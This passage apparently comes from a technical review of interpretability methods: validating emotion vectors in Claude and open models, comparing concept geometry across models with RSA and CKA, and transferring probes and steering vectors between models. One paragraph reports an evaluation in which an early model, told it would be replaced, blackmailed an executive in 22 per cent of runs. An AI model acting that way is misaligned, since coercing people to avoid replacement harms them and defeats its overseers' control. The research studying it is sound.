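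Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude keeps track of a speaker's emotion even when it isn't relevant to the current sentence. They trained a logistic-regression probe on dialogues in which a character expresses an emotion, hides it or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. On natural documents, however, its scores were very low, and the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

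The researchers' main emotion vectors did better, activating strongly on passages that illustrate the intended emotion. They published example passages but did not report a rate for how often this happened.

Hollowell compared each vector's scores on its own stories with its scores on 47,274 documents from public web, book and chat collections, about 25 million tokens in all. For every vector, the average score was at least 1.01 standard deviations higher on the stories than on the natural text, and the median difference was 2.08. The differences were largest for "playful" and "lazy" and smallest for words for diffuse distress, such as "troubled" and "upset". A vector should score highly on the stories it came from, so this shows mainly that the signal from each of the 171 vectors can be distinguished from the variation in ordinary text.

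Hollowell judges the highest-scoring passages generally apt, but most of those for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. Scores in those passages peaked on contractions such as "didn't" and on citations, and a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both.

Other peaks fell near emotional content but on an odd token. For 36 of the 171 vectors, the highest score was on a numeral, typically the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name in a chat log. In "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the digit can score higher than "overjoyed". This might be an accident of the placeholder, or the model might gather information about a person's feelings at the name. For the second explanation, Hollowell cites a 2023 study by Tigges and colleagues that found sentiment summarised at names and punctuation. Removing the emotion direction at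 those tokens alone and checking whether the model's predictions change could help distinguish the two.

Among the top 20 documents for each vector, 148 contained the vector's own emotion word, but the peak fell on that word in only 9 of them. This is some evidence that the vectors aren't simply word detectors. It also means that the peak token is not a reliable guide to where the model represents the emotion.

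Vectors for similar emotions were hard to tell apart on natural text. Hollowell looked at the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors. These 320 passages contained only 72 different peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. In Hollowell's words, the fear family acts there "as a single racing-heart detector". This is roughly what we would expect if Claude gave most of its frightened characters the same physical symptoms. It could also reflect how people write about fear, and testing which explanation is right would require stories from another source.

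In the last natural-text check, Hollowell correlated the scores of each pair of emotion vectors across the tokens of natural documents, then compared these correlations with the cosine similarities between the vectors. The two measures matched closely (r = 0.907). Subtracting each document's average score, so that topic could not drive the result, lowered r only to 0.895.

This evidence is less independent than it seems, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction have to give nearly the same scores on any text. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' scores would exactly equal their cosine similarity, whatever the vectors stood for. A high match therefore doesn't show that the vectors represent emotions. Rotating all 171 vectors together would give a baseline, because it keeps the angles between them but changes their directions.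 The result also covers only 723 of the documents, chosen because at least one vector scored very highly on them. Hollowell had not stored token-level scores for the rest.

### Near-identical prompts

Natural documents differ in many ways, so a high score on one could have several explanations. Prompts that differ in only one detail allow a more controlled comparison. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", changing only the number, and measured emotion-vector activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The activation changed with the dose.

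In a related pair of prompts, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. Early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit that changed. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the 8,000 mg version, and the gap was largest just before the reply. Because the prompts differ only in that digit, topic, length and style can't explain the gap, and static embeddings could contribute only through the digit. The user sounds cheerful in both versions, so the vector isn't merely tracking the tone of the message.

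These prompts don't show which concept the vector tracks. An overdose is frightening, but it is also dangerous, urgent and medical, and a vector for any of these would probably react. A vector for large numbers would too, so a good set of prompts includes some in which the larger number is good news. Another minimal change is to negate the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. Early layers responded to the emotion word in both cases, but by the late layers, activation had dropped to near zero for the negated version.

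A broader but looser test uses 12 messages that each imply a different emotion without naming it. In Claude, the matching vectors were strongly active. Hollowell's version on Gemma failed because the highest-scoring vector was wrong for all 12 messages. Some vectors scored high on every message. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average across the messages, the right emotion was among the top 15 of 171 every time. But Hollowell chose that correction after seeing the failure and doesn't count it as a result. Hollowell also took the activations from the end of the user's message, a weaker place to measure in Claude than the colon before the reply.

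### Steering

All the checks so far are observational. They show when a vector is active, but not whether it affects what the model does. Hollowell ran only observational checks, while Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model with their vectors.

Researchers measured Claude's stated preferences among 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone commit fraud. The model chose one activity from every possible pair, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. The researchers used these choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, the type of rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

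They then split the activities in half and added an emotion vector to the activations on the tokens describing one half. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was evenly matched with another before steering would win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the steering effect closely matched the vector's earlier correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

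This is good evidence that the vectors affect choices. It doesn't show that each contains only its own emotion. Suppose a vector is the sum of a part c for the concept and a part x for a confound. Steering adds both:

h′ = h + α(c + x)

For a small α, a measured behaviour changes by about α(g · c + g · x), where g is the direction in which changing the activations increases the behaviour fastest. The experiment measures only the sum of the two terms. In the earlier example, the contaminated vector (2, 2) would make the model's writing more fearful and its sentences shorter, but someone who checked only for fear would count this as a success.

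In the preference results, an emotion's link to preference correlated with its pleasantness, as rated by a language model (r = 0.76). Much of the "blissful" effect may therefore come from general pleasantness, which "joyful" and "content" presumably share.

Strong steering can also make the model misidentify the activity. At a strength of 0.3 times the average length of an activation, Claude described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. The preference experiment also used 0.5, so some of the shift could come from the model misidentifying the activities it was choosing between. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model.

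The researchers tested for one kind of contamination, in which the vectors contain the plots of the stories. Steering with such vectors might make the model invent evictions or lost rings. When they asked Claude "What just happened?" while steering with each of 12 vectors, it still replied that it had no context, sometimes in a tone that matched the emotion. Specific events from the stories are therefore unlikely to dominate the vectors. The test doesn't cover subtler associations, such as the one between desperation and urgency.

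The association between desperation and urgency could matter for the study's blackmail results. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Across a set of such scenarios, adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. But "urgent" and "urg" are among the five tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most, and time pressure alone might push a model towards drastic action. Researchers could measure how much of the effect is due to urgency by steering with a separate urgency vector, and then with the "desperate" vector after removing the urgency direction from it.

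## Comparing the geometry of concepts in two models

A researcher who has checked a set of emotion vectors in one model may want to know whether a second model represents the emotions the same way. Comparing the vectors entry by entry won't work, because each model has its own arbitrary axes and the vectors often differ in their number of entries (2,048 in SmolLM2-1.7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B).

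One way around this is to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, which the next section covers. The alternative is to compare only the relations between concepts within each model. For example, we can check in any model, whatever its axes, whether "afraid" lies closer to "nervous" than to "calm".

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they compared brains with each other and with computer models. Their solution, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares the similarities between items in each system instead of the activity patterns themselves. *Representational geometry* explains that researchers then don't have to match units in one system to units in the other, which can require a separate experiment.

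For concept vectors, the researcher first computes the cosine similarity of every pair within each model:

s_ij = (v_i · v_j) / (|v_i| |v_j|)

With n concepts there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The next step is to rank the pairs in each model from most to least similar. If no two pairs tie, Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two models, so ρ is 1 when the orders match.

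As an example, two models might represent the same four concepts as vectors. Model A's vectors have two entries: afraid (1, 0), nervous (3, 1), calm (−1, 2) and happy (−2, 1). Model B's have three: afraid (2, 0, 1), nervous (2, 1, 0), calm (0, 1, 2) and happy (−2, 1, 2).

| Pair | Similarity in A | Rank in A | Similarity in B | Rank in B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| afraid, nervous | 0.95 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
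| calm, happy | 0.80 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| nervous, calm | −0.14 | 3 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 |
| afraid, calm | −0.45 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| nervous, happy | −0.71 | 5 | −0.45 | 6 | 1 |
| afraid, happy | −0.89 | 6 | −0.30 | 5 | 1 |

The d² column adds up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. The broad arrangement is the same in both models, but they differ in whether "afraid" or "nervous" is further from the two pleasant emotions.

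A correlation of 0.89 means little with only four concepts. To see what chance would give, the researcher can shuffle the names of the concepts in model B and recompute the correlation. There are 24 ways to assign the four names, and three of them, including the correct one, give 0.89 or more. Swapping "afraid" and "nervous" gives a correlation of 1. The researcher should shuffle the names rather than the six similarities, because each vector belongs to three pairs and so the similarities are not independent.

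### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a related measure for neural networks, centred kernel alignment (CKA). It uses dot products instead of cosines and skips the ranking. Put model A's vectors in the rows of a table X and model B's in the rows of Y, and subtract each column's average. The dot products between all pairs of rows make two square tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Then

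CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

with each sum running over all i and j. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating either space, shifting all its vectors together or changing its overall scale doesn't affect CKA, but stretching it along one direction does. A measure that stayed the same under every reversible linear transformation would remove the effect of stretching, but Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure can't tell representations apart when there are at least as many dimensions as items. Concept vectors nearly always have that many dimensions. Hollowell's replication, for instance, had 171 vectors with 4,608 entries each.

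In the four-concept example, CKA also happens to be 0.89, but the two measures can differ. Doubling the length of model A's "happy" vector leaves every cosine and the rank correlation unchanged but raises CKA to 0.97. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders such measures by which changes to the distances between items leave them unaffected. CKA is unaffected only by multiplying all the distances by one number. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of distances is also unaffected by adding a constant, and a rank correlation is unaffected by any change that keeps the order. Two models can therefore have a rank correlation of 1 and a CKA below 1.

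CKA also has a chance level well above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score for unrelated data grows with the ratio of dimensions to items. In an extreme case, two sets of 21 vectors, each with 4,096 random entries, would have a CKA of about 0.99. Each vector has a large dot product with itself and a small one with every other vector, so the diagonals of K and L match regardless of what the vectors represent. Real concept vectors vary along fewer directions and should have a lower chance level, but the researcher can find out how much lower only by shuffling. The rank correlation in RSA leaves out each vector's similarity to itself, and it averages zero over all possible shuffles.

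### Which layer to compare with which

Both measures compare one layer from each model, but layer 12 of a 28-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 32-layer one. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks that differ only in their random starting weights or their width, where earlier measures failed. Matching layers is harder when the architectures differ. Researchers match them by relative depth, pick a layer in each model by a separate criterion, or try every pair and report the best.

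Comparing two models at the same relative depth can be misleading. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the main axis of Apertus-8B's emotion vectors had almost no correlation with human valence ratings in the first half of the network, then passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked by layer 16 of 42 and, on Apertus's stories, had fallen to near zero by layer 18. Someone who compared the two models at 38 per cent depth would find valence in Gemma but not in Apertus, although both represent it at some layer.

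Two layers with a high CKA don't necessarily share a valence axis. Van der Ben and colleagues computed CKA between the layers of each model, and no two layers of Gemma scored below 0.73, even on opposite sides of the drop in valence. The overall arrangement of 171 emotions can evidently stay similar while its main axis stops lining up with pleasantness. Part of that 0.73 could also be similarity expected by chance.

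Trying every pair of layers avoids missing a match, but it inflates the best score even more than picking the best layer of a single model does. A 28-layer and a 32-layer model have 896 pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search 200 times on shuffled data. Each search uses one shuffle for all layers of one model. The real score counts only to the extent that it exceeds nearly all the best scores from the shuffled data.

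Across 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, uncorrected CKA rose with the language model's ability (r = 0.86), which looked like evidence that better models converge on one representation. After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models agree on each item's nearest neighbours, the correlation with ability stayed at about 0.85 after correction.

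Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend, because the chance level of a maximum rises as activations vary along more directions. When they fixed the layers in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, corrected CKA still showed a trend in the same direction. Choosing the layers before looking at the agreement avoids the problem, whoever is right about vision and language.

### Jeong's twelve models

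Jeong used RSA to compare the emotion vectors of twelve small models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of six. The vectors covered 21 categories, 20 emotions and "neutral", which makes 210 pairs. Jeong gave every model the same short third-person passages. At every layer, Jeong recorded the activation at each passage's last token and subtracted the average over all 21 categories. For the comparison, Jeong used the layer in each model where the vectors were least similar to one another on average, which was between 35 and 58 per cent of the way through the model. Jeong chose each model's layer separately, so the method doesn't favour layers that happen to agree across models.

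Five of the six families had much the same geometry. Among their instruction-tuned versions, the rank correlations ran from 0.74 (Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B) to 0.92 (the two Llama models), with an average of 0.83. The exception was Google's Gemma-3 1B. Its instruction-tuned version correlated with the other five at 0.53 to 0.63, and its base version correlated with every other model at about 0.20, including its own instruction-tuned version:

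| Model | Anisotropy, base | Anisotropy, instruction-tuned | Correlation between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

(Anisotropy, which Jeong blames for Gemma's results, is explained below.)

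The agreement among the other five models is impressive, given that they come from four companies and vary in size, but there are two reasons to interpret it carefully. The first is that every model read the same passages. This removes differences between texts as a confound, but it also means that any peculiarity of the passages can affect all the models' results. If the "grateful" and "happy" passages are both about gifts, for example, any competent model will place the two emotions close together. Static embeddings reproduced much of the emotion geometry in Hollowell's replication, so vocabulary alone could account for a good part of a correlation of 0.83.

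A study may also use few passages. Jeong's earlier study used three per emotion, and the twelve-model study draws on the collection used throughout the series. An outside classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 27 of those 60 passages: 14 of the 15 about basic emotions such as anger, and 13 of the other 45. However, the classifier has only seven categories, so it was unlikely to recognise emotions such as "brooding".

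The other reason is that a rank correlation can be high even when two models share only one broad distinction. Suppose both models separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions but otherwise arrange them independently. Two pleasant or two unpleasant emotions would always rank as more similar than one of each, but the order within each of these two groups of pairs would be random. If about half the emotions are pleasant, ρ would be about 0.75, roughly the lowest value among Jeong's five families. The real models probably don't divide emotions so cleanly, since Jeong's earlier study found little organisation by pleasantness in models of this size. Recomputing the correlation within the unpleasant emotions alone would still help show whether the models also share a finer arrangement.

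In Jeong's study, when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 gave up its correct one in eight of ten scenarios and Llama 3.2 in two of ten. Qwen was also worse at following formatting instructions. Yet the two models' emotion geometries correlated at 0.81, from which Jeong infers that the difference in behaviour must arise outside the emotion representation. That may be true, but there was little reason to expect a model's arrangement of emotions such as "gloomy" and "proud" to depend on how easily it abandons a correct answer.

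### Anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's activations to point in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Jeong measured it as the average cosine similarity between the activations for 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." At the layers used for the comparison, it ranged from 0.49 in Mistral to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma.

To see how this distorts a comparison of cosines, suppose that activations average (100, 0) over all emotions, (97, 1) over "happy" passages and (97, −1) over "sad" ones, and that only the second entry depends on the emotion. The "happy" and "sad" averages have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, so the raw activations look almost identical. Subtracting the overall average, as Jeong did, leaves (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), which still have a similarity of 0.8. A slight variation along the dominant direction (the first entry), perhaps caused by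 how the passages end, outweighs the emotion. In a model without that variation, the vectors would be (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1.

Rounding makes this worse, because Jeong ran the models with 16-bit numbers. Near 1,000, neighbouring 16-bit values are half a unit apart, so small differences on top of a large shared value can disappear. Gemma's base version gave no valid numbers from about layer 12 onwards. Jeong's measurements come from layer 9, but rounding may have affected that layer too.

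An obvious remedy is to correct each model's similarities for its anisotropy, and Jeong's first analysis did this. It subtracted a baseline a from every entry in a model's table and divided by the table's spread b:

s′ = (s − a) / b

Subtracting a constant from every similarity in one model's table and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the table's correlation with another model's. If three pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, then subtracting 0.4 and dividing by 0.1 turns them into 5, 4 and 1. The order is the same, so Spearman's correlation is the same. Pearson's correlation doesn't change either, because the covariance and the standard deviation change by the same factor, which cancels.

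A correction has to change the vectors before the researcher computes any cosines. In the example, deleting the first entry from (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) makes the two emotions opposites, as they should be. The Claude emotion study similarly removed the main directions of variation in neutral text. Jeong mentions such a correction but did not try it on Gemma, so nobody yet knows whether the corrected vectors would have a normal emotion geometry.

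Jeong instead recommends reporting anisotropy next to every correlation and treating models with anisotropy above 0.95 as unreliable. This seems a sensible warning, but the threshold is based on a single model family. Gemma's two versions both exceed it and have nearly the same anisotropy, yet one correlates with the other families at about 0.2 and the other at about 0.6.

The base version's eleven correlations are all between 0.17 and 0.25, and Jeong also takes this similarity as a sign of noise. But ten of the other models have nearly the same geometry as one another, so anything that correlates at 0.2 with one of them will correlate at about 0.2 with the rest, whether it is noise or an orderly arrangement of a different kind.

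### How far the method moves the result

The correlations between families look even higher next to those Jeong got by measuring one model in two ways. The first three rows recall results from the comparison of generators, and the last is new:

| What differs between the two measurements | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings for writing stories | 0.02 | 0.03 |
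| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, writing stories | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Reading at 16 bits or writing at 8 bits | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The concept geometries of two different models that read the same passages match far more closely than two geometries of one model made with different methods. Comparing published vectors is therefore risky. If one team makes vectors for Mistral from stories Mistral wrote, another makes vectors for Llama from ready-made passages, and the two geometries correlate at 0.2, the difference in method alone could explain the low correlation. Conversely, two studies that use the same texts may agree partly because of those texts.

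The individual rows are less reliable than the general lesson. In Mistral, switching both from reading to writing and from 16 bits to 8 gave more agreement (0.41) than making either switch alone (0.09 and 0.22). The two changes might somehow offset each other. A simpler explanation is that the vectors from the 16-bit stories written with the earlier study's settings were odd, since each of the first three rows uses them and the fourth does not.

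The near-zero agreement in the second row may also come from using only one story per emotion in one of the two versions. The first version used five prompts and ten stories per prompt for each emotion, and read the activation halfway through each story. The second used one prompt and a single randomly sampled story of at most 100 tokens, and read the last token. (The paper once describes this second version as an 8-bit run, but the numbers fit only its description as a 16-bit run.) A vector made from one story about guilt will contain a good deal of that story's plot. Rerunning the second version with the same settings and a new random story might have given an equally low correlation.

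### Baselines and ceilings

In the main comparison, Jeong gave every model the same texts and used the same procedure at the same precision, which are two of the controls a study like this needs. Jeong had to record the activations with two software libraries, but checked them against each other on Llama 3.2 3B, where their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.999998.

The study lacks a shuffled baseline, which would take seconds to compute on a laptop. If the 210 similarities were independent, shuffling the names of the emotions would typically give a correlation about 0.07 above or below zero. They aren't independent, so the real spread may be wider. Correlations of 0.74 and above are too large for this to matter, but Mistral's 0.09 may be no better than chance, and the 0.20 for the base version of Gemma could reflect a weak resemblance or none.

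The other missing control is a ceiling, which shows how well a measurement agrees with itself when repeated. A researcher can split the passages for each emotion into two halves, make a set of vectors from each half, and correlate the two geometries within one model. If the halves agree at r_A in model A and r_B in model B, and each model reads a different half, then even models with identical underlying geometry would be expected to correlate at only about

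√(r_A × r_B)

The formula is for Pearson correlations and is approximate for rank correlations. With self-agreement of 0.9 in one model and 0.4 in the other, the ceiling is 0.6, so a correlation of 0.55 between the models would be close to full agreement. If self-agreement were 0.95 in both models, the same 0.55 would point to a real difference.

The comparisons between base and instruction-tuned versions are the closest thing to a ceiling in Jeong's data. Outside Gemma they range from 0.92 to 0.99, so the measurement is stable when the weights change a little and the passages stay the same. They don't show whether it would be stable with new passages. Jeong's earlier study did leave out one passage at a time in SmolLM2 and found that the average similarity between emotions barely changed, but an average can stay the same while some pairs become more similar and others less.

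Differences among the high correlations are hard to interpret without a ceiling. Jeong interprets the 0.92 correlation between the two Llama models as a family resemblance that persists despite their difference in size. That may be right, but with another set of passages, a different pair might have the highest correlation. Testing this would require new passages, because three per emotion are too few to split well. If a different author or generator wrote the new passages, and one model processed the old set while the other processed the new, quirks of a shared text could no longer raise the correlation.

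## Moving a probe or steering vector from one model to another

RSA can show that two models arrange emotions similarly, but it doesn't produce a vector to use in the second model. A researcher with a good deception probe for one model may want to use it in another without labelling new examples there. That requires a transfer map, a function that estimates one model's activations from the other's.

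Fitting a map from one model to another requires activations from both. Anyone could move Hollowell's emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B to another open model, but only Anthropic, which has access to Claude's activations, could move a vector into or out of Claude.

### Fitting a transfer map

The researcher runs the same texts through models A and B and pairs up the activations. The usual map multiplies A's activation by a table of weights, M, and adds a list of constants, b:

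h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Least squares chooses M and b to minimise the squared error over all the pairs. Ridge regression, a common version, adds a penalty on large weights:

Σ |h_B − M h_A − b|² + α × (sum of the squared weights in M)

The researcher chooses α by measuring the error on texts left out of the fit. The texts can be about anything, but a successful transfer is more convincing if they are unrelated to the concept.

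Orthogonal Procrustes, the main alternative, lets M rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. Each row of X is one of A's activations minus A's average, and each row of Y is the same for B. The singular value decomposition splits YᵀX into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation, written UΣVᵀ. Leaving out the stretches gives R = UVᵀ, the rotation or reflection with the smallest squared error. If the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, R can match only part of the larger space.

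Both maps are flexible. For two models whose activations each have 4,096 entries, M has about 16.8 million weights, and a rotation still has about 8.4 million free parameters.

Pairing activations is harder when the models split text into different tokens, because A's 30th token may have no counterpart in B. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, avoided the problem by using models that share a tokenizer, so every token gave a pair. Sadeghi and Becker took one pair per text, at its last token. They also used the first half of each sentence as a separate text, so some recordings came from the middle of a sentence. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used only single words that are one token in all five of their model families.

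### Why probes and steering vectors move differently

A steering vector is a change to an activation. If a researcher adds δ to A's activation, the map's estimate for B changes by

(M(h_A + δ) + b) − (M h_A + b) = Mδ

The constants cancel, so the steering vector for B is Mδ.

A probe is a rule for scoring activations. Before A's probe w can score one of B's activations, the researcher has to turn that activation into one of A's, which takes a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Then

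w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

where Nᵀ, the transpose of N, is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw. The constant w · c adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the AUC, though it does matter to anyone who wants to keep A's threshold.

Suppose that activations have two entries and that the B-to-A map doubles the first and halves the second, so N = diag(2, 0.5). The A-to-B map is its inverse, diag(0.5, 2). The vector (1, 1) in model A then becomes (2, 0.5) in B if it is used as a probe, and (0.5, 2) if it is used as a steering vector. The cosine similarity between these two results is only 2/4.25 = 0.47.

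Moving a probe from model A to model B with the rule for steering vectors can reverse its ranking of activations. For example, B's activations (3, 1) and (1, 4) correspond to (6, 0.5) and (2, 2) in A, where the probe scores them 6.5 and 4. The correctly moved probe, (2, 0.5), gives the same scores in B. The steering-vector rule produces (0.5, 2) instead, which gives scores of 3.5 and 8.5 and ranks the second activation higher.

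The problem disappears if the map is a rotation, because a rotation's transpose is also its inverse. In practice, maps fitted with ridge regression also stretch activations, and they have no exact inverse when the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps to and from the other model separately. Chen and colleagues fitted both together, with a penalty on how much an activation changes when it is mapped to the other model and back.

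### Two experiments within model families

Chen and colleagues used ordinary web text to fit maps between the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at a layer about three-quarters of the way through each model. To see how much the maps lose, they ran a text through one model up to that layer, translated the activations, and ran the other model's remaining layers on the result. The 2B model's prediction error was 8 per cent higher than normal when it worked from translated 9B activations, and the 9B model's was 39 per cent higher than normal in the other direction.

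They then carried vectors that make a model reply in another language. For each of 20 languages, they subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on matching text in that language, taken from proceedings of the European Parliament. While a model answered 163 prompts, none of which asked for another language, they set each activation's component along the vector to its usual value on text in the target language. They worked out this value afresh in the receiving model, so the map supplied the direction but not the strength. The table gives the percentage of replies in the intended language, which was at most 1 without steering:

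| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |

Transfer worked almost perfectly for German and not at all for Czech. Chen and colleagues found that it tended to work better for languages that are more common in web text. They fitted the map between the two models on web text, which contains far more German than Czech, so the failures may be due more to how the map was fitted than to differences between the models. Refitting it on text in all 20 languages would test this.

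In the French row, the 9B model's own vector scored only 9 per cent in that model, yet it produced French 77 per cent of the time in the smaller model, and the smaller model's vector worked well in the 9B model. The 9B model's own vectors scored below 10 per cent for nine languages, whose codes are consecutive in alphabetical order, from fr (French) to ro (Romanian). This looks more like a fault in part of the experiment than a fact about the languages. Either way, 9 per cent isn't a sensible ceiling for French.

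The maps were worse at transferring vectors for instructions about reply format between the chat versions of the same two models. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because chat prompts contain special markers that were not in the web text used to fit the maps.

The probe tests used smaller models, from the Pythia and GPT-2 families. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M's activations was about as accurate in Pythia 160M as a probe trained on Pythia 160M's own activations. We can't compare this with the steering results because both the models and the tasks differ.

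Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between two models' unembedding vectors, without recording any activations. A model has one fixed unembedding vector per token, and it scores each possible next token by comparing that token's vector with the final activation. Adding a token's unembedding vector to the final activation makes that token more likely, and the residual stream carries additions from earlier layers forward. The map might therefore work in the middle layers too.

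Lee and colleagues fitted such maps by least squares on 100,000 tokens. They steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, and measured how likely the model was to choose, from two answers, the one that shows the behaviour. In the GPT-2 family, they subtracted a toxicity vector while the models continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text. They report that in most cases a transferred vector had much the same effect as the receiving model's own.

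The baselines for the carried vectors were no steering and the target model's own vector, but not a random direction. This matters most for toxicity, because strong enough steering in any direction could make the text less toxic by making it less coherent. The tokens closest to the carried vectors are some evidence that they keep their meaning. For example, after a vector that promotes taking a small reward now over a large one later is moved from the 8B model to the 3B, its closest tokens include "simpler" and "immediate".

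### Probing and steering across three families

Models in one family often share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so transfer between families is a harder test. Sadeghi and Becker tested transfer in both directions between each pair of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts without concept labels, then used them to transfer probes and difference-of-means steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment.

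They compared each carried direction with the receiving model's own:

share of probing kept = (AUC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUC of own probe − 0.5)

share of steering kept = effect of carried vector / effect of own vector

For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in how strongly the model prefers a true answer to the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones. As in their single-model tests, Sadeghi and Becker compared vectors at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally.

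The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the performance of the target model's own probe. The transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent, a smaller share than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance for calling a concept shared for probing, for steering or for both, and nine of the cases are inconclusive by those thresholds. The 12 cases come from only three models, and anything peculiar to Gemma would affect eight of them.

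AUC also makes the carried probes look better than they are. Suppose B's own probe has an AUC of 0.96 and the carried one 0.89. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the carried probe keeps 0.39 of 0.46, or 85 per cent. But if the scores in each group follow bell curves, the two groups' averages are about 2.5 standard deviations apart with B's own probe and 1.7 with the carried one, so the carried probe keeps 70 per cent of the distance. By this measure, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, still more than the steering vectors did in 9 of the 12 cases.

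Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in activations on new neutral texts but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truth and sentiment. A probe can still work with a poor map if the map preserves the few directions that the probe uses.

Sadeghi and Becker also swapped the rules on purpose, carrying probes as though they were steering vectors and steering vectors as though they were probes. For probes carried into Gemma, the swap reduced the share kept from between 86 and 91 per cent to between −10 and 17 per cent. For probes carried between the other models or out of Gemma, it reduced the share less, to between 62 and 87 per cent. Steering vectors did worse under the probe rule in all 12 cases. The two rules are the same for a Procrustes rotation, which carried probes about as well as the ridge map did, except for sentiment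 probes carried into Gemma.

For sentiment in Gemma, the transferred steering vectors had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector but still had 72 and 70 per cent of its effect. The mismatch comes from Gemma's own vector, which has an AUC of only 0.63 as a probe, so most of its length probably lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. A low cosine similarity to the receiving model's vector is therefore weak evidence that a transfer has failed.

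### When the labels depend on the model

A review's sentiment label is the same for every model, but some labels depend on the model as well as the text, such as Sadeghi and Becker's third concept, "unknown". They asked each model 4,000 short factual questions and allowed it to reply "I don't know". Each model gave its most probable answer and five randomly sampled ones, and a question counted as unknown to that model if none of the six was correct.

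The models abstained so often that abstentions make up most of the "unknown" group, with 82 per cent in Llama, 92 in Qwen and 68 in Gemma. Wrong answers make up the rest. In Llama, the difference of means is therefore

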